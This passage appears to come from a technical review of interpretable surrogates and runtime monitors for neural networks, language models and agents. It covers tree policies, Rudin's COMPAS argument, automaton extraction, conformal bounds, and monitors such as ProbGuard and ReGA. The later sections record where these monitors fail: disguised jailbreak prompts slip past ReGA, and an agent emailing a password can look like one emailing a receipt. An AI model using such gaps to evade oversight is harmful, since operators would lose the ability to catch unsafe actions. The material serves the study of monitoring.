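*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) also trains trees by imitation, but lets their nodes test the difference between two features, such as the paddle's position minus the ball's. The method then converts the finished tree into Python code that a person can edit. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. They also matched it on half-cheetah, a simulated robot, but could not control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. The Atari programs received a list of object positions instead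 of the screen image, so other software had to handle the hard problem of vision.

Kohler and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the benefit of VIPER's weighting. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly using VIPER, and one with 7,967 nodes using plain DAGGER. On the same game, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of equal size played about equally well under either method. The two studies used different networks and trees, so the weighting may still help in some settings.

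### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, nobody should keep a neural network and explain it if a simple model can do the job. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, so any explanation worth having alongside it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust either model.

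Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores fairly well using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

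She also disputes that simple models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules, found one that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers on a questionnaire that long, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

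Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black-box models when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies profit from keeping their models secret.

The 90% argument is weaker when a user can run both models on the case at hand and see whether their outputs disagree. But the user still can't see whether the models have different reasons for their outputs, which was the problem with COMPAS. The CORELS comparison also doesn't show that three rules can replace a neural network. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

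Later evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate, and another on public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a similarly small gap between its best black box, with an AUC of 0.917, and an interpretable model, with 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A predictor built only from explanations of the black box lost little accuracy, which the paper takes as support for keeping the black box and explaining it.

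This reply relies on average accuracy, so it doesn't address errors concentrated in rare cases. The same study also illustrates Rudin's warning that people who explain a black box have two models to debug. The researchers first read LIME's output in the obvious way, which reversed the direction of every explanation. They caught the mistake and added a test on a model whose output was known to rise with one feature.

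LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that simple text classifiers had used, so the claim that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance is too strong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) attributes this claim to some critics, who go further than Rudin.

Rudin's proposal works best where short models perform well. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, which makes it as unreadable as a network, and it scored about 4% lower than the network it replaced. No readable replacement exists for large language models, so an auditor has to examine the network itself.

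### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* to build deterministic finite automata as surrogates for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. L* learns from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular string is accepted. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a counterexample.

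Suppose the teacher accepts strings of a's and b's that never contain two a's in a row. L* first asks about the empty string, "a" and "b". The teacher accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The teacher rejects the proposal and gives the counterexample "aa". L* now knows that what follows a string matters, so it asks about each beginning both alone and with an extra "a" on the end:

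| Beginning | Alone | Followed by "a" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept |
| a | accept | reject |
| b | accept | accept |
| aa | reject | reject |
| ab | accept | accept |
| aaa | reject | reject |
| aab | reject | reject |

There are three different rows, so L* proposes three states. One is for strings that may be followed by an "a", one for strings that have just had an "a", and one for strings that have already broken the rule. This automaton is correct, so the teacher accepts it.

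When the teacher is a network, anyone can answer a membership query by running it. Equivalence queries are harder, because no algorithm can answer them exactly for every recurrent network. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, built by dividing the network's internal vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. A program can easily compare this automaton with the one L* proposes. When the two disagree about a string, the program runs the network on that string. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, its regions were too coarse, so the program splits one of them and compares again.

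Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network. A match between the two automata proves much less, since both may be wrong in the same way. In one of 54 experiments on random languages, extraction stopped at a two-state automaton that was a poor match for the network. (In 36 of them, it recovered exactly the language on which the researchers had trained the network.)

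Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, a counterexample search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no errors. The invalid addresses in the test set were valid ones with a few characters changed, so the test covered only a small part of what the network could get wrong.

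The automaton extracted from the email network had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The errors found were still real, because the program had checked each one on the network. A surrogate used for search doesn't need high fidelity as long as someone tests its candidate errors on the target network.

For a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, each counterexample found by the search added one level of nesting to the surrogate automaton, which reached eight levels. With random sampling, the automaton reached two. Near the end, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

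### Checking one property at a time

An auditor often cares about one rule, such as "every accepted address contains an @ sign", and doesn't need a surrogate that reproduces the rest of the network's behavior. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses the rule to guide the extraction. The auditor writes the rule as an automaton A that accepts every permitted string. The L* algorithm then builds a candidate surrogate H for the network R, and a program checks exactly whether H accepts any string that A rejects.

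If H accepts a forbidden string, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the string is a real violation. If the network rejects it, the alarm was false, and L* uses the string to correct H. When H accepts no forbidden strings, the program samples random strings and looks for any that the network accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* uses it to correct H. If it finds none in the sample, the program reports that the property holds.

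The weak point is that last step. A proof that H obeys the rule applies to the network only if H accepts everything the network accepts, and the program has merely sampled for exceptions. An H that accepts only addresses with an @ sign would pass the exact check, while the email network would go on accepting "25.net". In symbols,

P(R accepts, A forbids) ≤ P(R accepts, H rejects)

because H rejects everything that A forbids. The network's violation rate is therefore no higher than this one-sided disagreement rate, which the samples can bound but can't show to be zero.

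Khmelnitsky and colleagues set the bound at 0.05% with 99.95% confidence, which takes about 17,000 random strings at the first check. They choose each letter at random, so the guarantee applies only to strings drawn that way. In the email alphabet of 38 characters, only one random six-character string in about two million ends in ".net", so 17,000 samples would almost certainly miss errors like those that Weiss and colleagues found. Testing the network directly against the rule on random strings would give the same kind of guarantee without a surrogate, but using a surrogate improves the search for violations.

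Khmelnitsky and colleagues measured this on 138 rules for 30 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per rule:

| Method | Rules with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed search | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

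Random sampling found the most violations, so errors in these networks can't have been very rare. The property-directed search was faster, needed a tenth of the queries, and found much shorter strings, which are easier to learn from. It also did far better than the two-step method of building an accurate surrogate first, and its automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319.

A short violation found in an automaton can also help an auditor find many more. One network wrongly accepted "abcee", and in the surrogate "abce" led back to the state where it started. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated that loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted all the resulting strings. In 81 of the 109 cases, they found loops that produced more than 20 further violations. Random sampling gives an auditor a list of errors but doesn't show how they are related.

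### Error bounds that allow for a shift

When an auditor finds no violation and can't replace the network, the remaining option is to say how large the surrogate's error is likely to be. Conformal prediction does this with few assumptions. A tester draws m fresh inputs, records the error |f(x) − g(x)| on each, and sorts the errors. For a miss rate of ε, the margin is the error ranked

⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

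from the smallest. With 999 inputs and ε = 0.05, it is the 950th smallest error. If the next input comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it falls within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. This is true for any target and any surrogate.

The guarantee is an average over inputs, so all the misses may be of one kind. In the ReLU example where one input in a thousand is negative, the margin would almost certainly be zero. That margin is valid at 95% but fails on every negative input. A smaller ε needs more data because the rank can't exceed m, and guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a million takes at least 999,999 inputs.

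*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) extends the margin to cases where the inputs change. The target is a simulator of a physical system, such as a quadcopter, and the surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the whole flight from the starting state. Existing tools can compute a set containing every flight the surrogate could predict from a range of starting states. Hashemi and colleagues widen this set by the conformal margin. If the widened set contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe with at least the stated probability.

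This method takes the largest scaled error over all 12 state variables and time steps, so one margin covers the entire flight. An earlier method set a separate margin for each of the 1,200 numbers in a flight. For a 99.99% guarantee, the earlier method would have needed at least 24 million simulated flights, while this one used 20,000.

To allow for a shift, the user states a limit τ on how far the real system's behaviour may differ from the simulator's. In the experiments, τ limits the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. An event with a probability of at least 1 − ε + τ in simulation then has a probability of at least 1 − ε in reality. For 90% coverage under a shift of up to 0.08, the tester therefore aims for 98% coverage in simulation, and the margin is about the 980th smallest of 999 errors instead of the 900th. The increase in the margin depends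 on the largest errors, so Hashemi and colleagues train the surrogate to keep a high quantile of its errors small instead of their average.

If ε is no larger than τ, no finite margin works, because the whole shift could fall on inputs where the surrogate's error is arbitrarily large, and the simulated data can't rule that out. This is a severe restriction for rare failures. A user who can tolerate one miss in a million must know that the shift changes the probability of every event by less than one in a million.

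Hashemi and colleagues tested the method by increasing the noise in their simulators. The last two columns show how often the surrogate's error stayed within the margin:

| System | Assumed limit τ | Measured shift | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage with allowance | Coverage without allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
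| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Ignoring the shift broke the guarantee every time. For the quadcopter, even the unadjusted sets still contained every test flight, because the calculation of the surrogate's possible flights had already made them too large. For the oscillator, the unadjusted set contained only 56.5% of the real trajectories.

The user has to supply τ, and the method provides no way to check it. Hashemi and colleagues knew that their limits held because they had created the shifted systems themselves and compared 300,000 trajectories from each with the simulator's. An operator with that many recordings from the real system could calibrate the margin on them directly, with no allowance for the difference from the simulator. Before deployment, the operator has no such recordings and has to guess τ.

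If the shift is larger than guessed, the guaranteed coverage falls by the difference. A margin that guarantees 80% coverage under a shift of 0.15 guarantees only 60% under a shift of 0.35. The simulated data look the same in both cases, so the operator gets no warning until the system is in use.

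## State-machine monitors for language models and agents

A guarantee calculated before deployment can fail without warning when the inputs change, so operators also want a monitor that checks the system while it runs. One common design uses a Markov chain as the surrogate for a language model or an agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching files or querying a database. Like an HMM, a Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities, but its states are visible because a program assigns one at every step.

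### Computing the risk from a chain

The designer first decides how to reduce each moment of a run to one of a few states. States based on events, such as which tool an agent has just called, require only black-box access. With white-box access, a program can group similar activations into states instead. The program then counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs and converts the counts to probabilities. From these it calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each of the other states.

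Suppose an agent in a "normal" state finishes its task with probability 0.9 and becomes "risky" with probability 0.1. From "risky", it does something unsafe with probability 0.2 and returns to normal with probability 0.8. If r_N and r_R are the chances of eventually reaching the unsafe state from each, then

r_N = 0.1 × r_R

r_R = 0.2 + 0.8 × r_N

The solution is r_R = 0.2/0.92, or about 21.7%, and r_N is about 2.2%. The program can solve these equations once and look up the answer at each step. If the operator sets the alarm at 10%, the alarm sounds whenever the agent becomes risky. About 78% of the runs in which the alarm sounds will end safely, even though the chain is exactly right.

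Rare events cause trouble because the probabilities come from counts. In this example, there is a 52% chance that 30 recorded runs contain no unsafe step. The estimate of 0.2 then becomes zero, and the monitor reports zero risk in every state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, reduce this problem by smoothing the counts. They estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j as

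(n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i α)

where n_ij is the number of times the move occurred, n_i is the number of moves out of state i, k_i is the number of moves out of i that the designer considers possible, and α is 1. If the agent was risky three times and always returned to normal, the estimated chance of an unsafe step is 1/5, which happens to be right. If it returned to normal 98 times out of 98, the estimate is 1/100. For an event that never occurred, the estimate therefore depends only on α and the amount of data. Smoothing also can't help with a danger for which the designer defined no state.

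A chain treats every visit to a state alike. Suppose "risky" covers two equally common situations, one with a 0.4 chance of an unsafe step and the other with no chance of one. The monitor reports 21.7% for both, while the true risks are about 41% and 2%. The designer would have to split the state to correct this, because more data would not help.

### Hand-written states

In ProbGuard, Wang and colleagues' monitor, the designer writes yes-or-no conditions, and each combination of answers is a state. In a kitchen, the conditions might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the room, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

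Wang and colleagues first tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In all seven test scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before the simulated car crashed or broke a traffic law. They measured false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios:

| Alarm when probability of staying safe is below | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
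|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

With the threshold that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. One gave 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to run. The longest warnings came with a different threshold, at which the alarm also sounded on every safe drive, so they are not evidence that the monitor can predict danger.

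The second test used a household agent in a simulated home, controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping can only cut a run short, so these figures also give rough rates of detection and false alarms. At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard stopped about 94% of the runs that would have become unsafe and 82% of those that would have succeeded. At 0.3, it stopped 28% and 18% of these groups. This is only slightly better than stopping runs at random.

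Warning the agent worked better, reducing unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%. Some of this effect is due to the language model, which had to respond sensibly to the warning. Giving the same warning at random moments would show how much the chain contributes. Wang and colleagues report no warning times for the household agent.

Wang and colleagues fitted each chain to only 30 runs. By their analysis, estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even that precision is poor for rare dangers, since an error of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, is more than four times the 2.2% risk in the example above. The analysis also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. They did not test whether a fitted chain works on a new task, under a deliberate attack, or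 with a different language model.

### One state per activity

Few developers will want to write conditions for every task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026) instead uses the agent's latest activity as its state. A coding agent might have states for searching, editing and running a program. Across twelve datasets, this produced automata with 7 to 43 states.

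The automata accounted for at least 99.7% of the steps in runs held out from fitting, where a step counts if the same pair of consecutive activities appeared in the training runs. But this measure distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. An automaton can therefore match an agent's behaviour almost perfectly by this measure without helping an operator detect failures.

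Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failure from details such as how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages in each state were, how many errors occurred, and how improbable its moves were. On complete runs, the AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets and was 0.89 on ATBench, the only one whose labels concern safety. Prediction is harder while a run is in progress. On SWE-agent, a dataset of coding runs, a simpler classifier had an AUC of 0.66 after a quarter of the run, 0.73 after half and 0.77 at the end.

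They also simulated a live monitor that raises an alarm mainly when the agent keeps returning to states it has already visited. The false-alarm rates below are approximate and follow from the published precision and recall:

| Dataset | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Average point of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 95.5% | 84% | 32% of the run |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 79.2% | 37% | 56% |
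| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 60.0% | 65% | 63% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 100% | 100% | 17% |

Cho and colleagues highlight an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.904 on SWE-agent. However, 84.3% of those runs fail, so flagging every run would score 0.914, as they acknowledge. Of the four monitors, only the airline one clearly separates failures from successes. A stricter rule worked better on SWE-agent, catching 38.9% of failures while flagging about 10% of successful runs, but on average it raised the alarm only after 63% of the run.

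This study did test whether a classifier trained on one language model works on another. It used four models, all released in the first half of 2025, that had attempted the same customer-service tasks. The average AUC was 0.877 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same model, and 0.786 when it was tested on a different one. Individual pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.99, so an operator who switches models should test the monitor again.

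Transfer between the two coding datasets was weaker. A classifier trained on SWE-smith had an AUC of 0.715 on SWE-agent, compared with 0.780 for one trained on SWE-agent itself. In the other direction, the AUC was 0.648, and simple statistics that ignored the automaton did slightly better, at 0.682.

The automata also detected runs in which Cho and colleagues had replaced 10% of the activities at random, with an AUC of at least 0.917. Random changes are a weak substitute for an attack, and Cho and colleagues did not test the automata against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. They note that a run can go undetected if its pairs of consecutive activities look normal. For example, an agent that emails a password to a thief performs the same activity as one that emails a receipt.

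They also reimplemented ProbGuard with one state per activity instead of hand-written conditions. This version's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 on five datasets, even though they reported the best of 20 settings for each. Their own method scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on the same datasets, but its classifier also used message lengths and error rates. The comparison suggests that ProbGuard depends heavily on well-chosen conditions, but doesn't show that one kind of chain is better than the other.

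### States read from activations

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build such chains from the activations of large language models. It simplified the activations, divided them into states, and fitted a Markov chain or an HMM to the sequence. It then labelled the states according to how well the model behaved in them. It was meant to be a general tool for detecting unusual inputs, adversarial attacks and false statements. For adversarial attacks, the AUC reached 0.83 in a study of 180 combinations of settings. An AUC doesn't specify an alarm threshold, so this figure doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

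In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) argue that a chain built from all of a model's activations needs too many states. They project the middle layer's activations onto eight directions, chosen from the model's activations on a mixture of harmful and harmless text, and group the projected activations into 32 states. A state's safety score is the share of the training inputs in it that were harmless. They also count transitions between states in harmless text only, so that an unusual transition lowers the score. ReGA adds up the scores for the last three states and the two transitions between them, and flags the input if the total is too low.

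In one five-state example, the request was for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The model began in a state with a safety score of 0.92 and, near the end of the request, moved to one with a score of 0.12. That transition has a probability of only 0.01 in harmless text. The total was 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34.

Unlike ProbGuard, ReGA does not calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state later. It checks the prompt before the model answers and the whole conversation before the user sees the reply, so it has no warning time in ProbGuard's sense. Wei and colleagues tested it on six models with about seven billion parameters each. On new examples from the training datasets, the average AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations. They then fixed two thresholds, one chosen for accuracy on the training data and one chosen to accept every harmless training example:

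| Inputs | Flagged, accuracy threshold | Flagged, lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from new datasets | 87% | 83% |
| Harmless, from new datasets | 3% | 1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 35% | 27% |
| WildJailbreak prompts only | 14% | 9% |

ReGA missed most jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a game. It missed about nine in ten of those from WildJailbreak, the most varied collection. Detection also varied by type of harm, with ReGA catching 72% of requests for hate speech but only 47% of requests for help with crimes.

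ReGA did much better than a chain built in LUNA's style. On HarmBench, one of the new sets of harmful prompts, ReGA caught 81% or 74% of the prompts, depending on the threshold, while the LUNA-style chain caught 21% or 2%. Wei and colleagues fitted a separate chain to each language model, including three larger models on which the AUC was at least 0.98. They did not test whether a chain fitted to one model works on another.

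### Proving that a monitor matches an HMM

A monitor built from a chain or HMM may make mistakes even when the chain or HMM describes the system correctly. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) show that these mistakes can be ruled out for systems whose HMM is known. Their monitors are small automata that receive only sensor readings. A correct monitor raises an alarm exactly when the probability that the system is in a dangerous state, given the readings so far, exceeds a threshold.

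In their example, a car's sensor reports "icy" both when the car is on ice and when it has left the road. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 13/22, or about 59%. With an alarm threshold of 25% and at most three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is always correct.

Van der Maas and Junges build these automata with the L* algorithm. Its equivalence queries can only be answered approximately when the target is a neural network, but a solver can answer them exactly for an HMM and a limited number of readings. One of their proofs covers about 10^22 possible sequences of readings. When they replaced the solver with up to 100,000 random samples, the resulting monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

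The exact check is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For an HMM with three states, one check took under a second with ten readings and about 21 minutes with 25. The proof applies only to the HMM, so if someone had distilled that HMM from a language model, a monitor with no errors on the HMM could still miss dangers that the HMM failed to reproduce.

### Whether the recovered states are real

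LUNA and ReGA divide activations into states, but a clustering algorithm produces the requested number of groups whether or not the network uses them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied this problem in networks trained on data from a known hidden Markov model.

The HMM had four states and six symbols. X varied how much each symbol revealed about the state while keeping the transition probabilities the same. In the easy version, a state could give its favourite symbol a probability of up to 0.78. In the hard version, no state gave any symbol more than 0.25. X trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, grouped their activations into four clusters, and matched each cluster to a true state. The error below is the average KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and those counted from the clusters:

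| Source of states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the trained network's error was 0.114, and a network with random weights did almost as well, at 0.120. That difference could easily be chance. So although the trained network's error is less than a third of the error for shuffled states, this isn't strong evidence that it had learned the HMM's states. The untrained network probably did well because its activations still depend on the symbols it has just received, and in the easy version those symbols reveal a lot about the state. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version.

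In the hard version, the recovered transitions were no better than random, but the network's predictions were close to the best possible. Its average loss was about 0.02 nats (natural-logarithm units) per symbol above the optimum at every level of difficulty. Good prediction requires a probability for each hidden state, and these probabilities can vary continuously without forming four clusters. In the hard version, even exact calculation with the true HMM identifies the current state only 38% of the time. Failing to find a few distinct states therefore doesn't mean that a network predicts badly.

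X also tested whether the clusters affect the network's output by replacing an activation with one from another sequence and measuring the change in the prediction. If a cluster works as a state, a replacement from the same cluster should change the prediction little, and less than one from a different cluster. In the easy version, the KL divergence between the original and new predictions was 0.009 for replacements from the same cluster and 0.236 for those from a different one, a gap of 0.227. The gap fell to 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one.

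Counting transitions shows only that someone can read states from the activations. The swaps add evidence that activations in the same cluster are nearly interchangeable for prediction, at least in the easy and medium versions. A related test replaced an activation with a cluster's centre. In the easy version, the correct cluster's centre moved the prediction toward the intended state's symbol probabilities, and a wrong cluster's centre moved it away. In the hard version, both had almost the same effect.

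X ran these interventions at one layer and one position, so they don't show that the network updates its state from step to step as a Markov chain does. The networks were also tiny, and X gave the clustering program the correct number of states. X concludes that the results don't support describing large language models as state machines.

### Useful predictions without a faithful model

A monitor can predict outcomes well without resembling the network's computation. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the customer-service runs of four language models, and it accounted for every step each model took. They conclude that the available tools and tasks shape the order of activities more than the choice of language model does. Such an automaton may help predict which runs will fail, but it can't explain how any of the four networks chooses its next action.

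An operator who only wants a warning doesn't need an explanation and can judge the monitor by how many failures it catches on new runs, how often it gives a false alarm, and whether it does better than flagging everything. An auditor needs more evidence before concluding that a network is safe because the monitor's chain has no path to an unsafe state. The path may be missing because the step never occurred in the recorded runs, or because the chain merged situations that the network treats differently.

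ReGA's results do not show what its states represent. Its harmful training examples were mostly direct requests, so a "harmful" state might reflect their wording more than the language model's internal representation of harm. That would explain why detection fell from 87% to 35% on jailbreak prompts. The language model could also fail to represent disguised requests as harmful, in which case ReGA may be describing it accurately. Swapping activations between "harmful" and "safe" states and checking whether the model's refusals change would help distinguish these explanations, but Wei and colleagues tested only detection.
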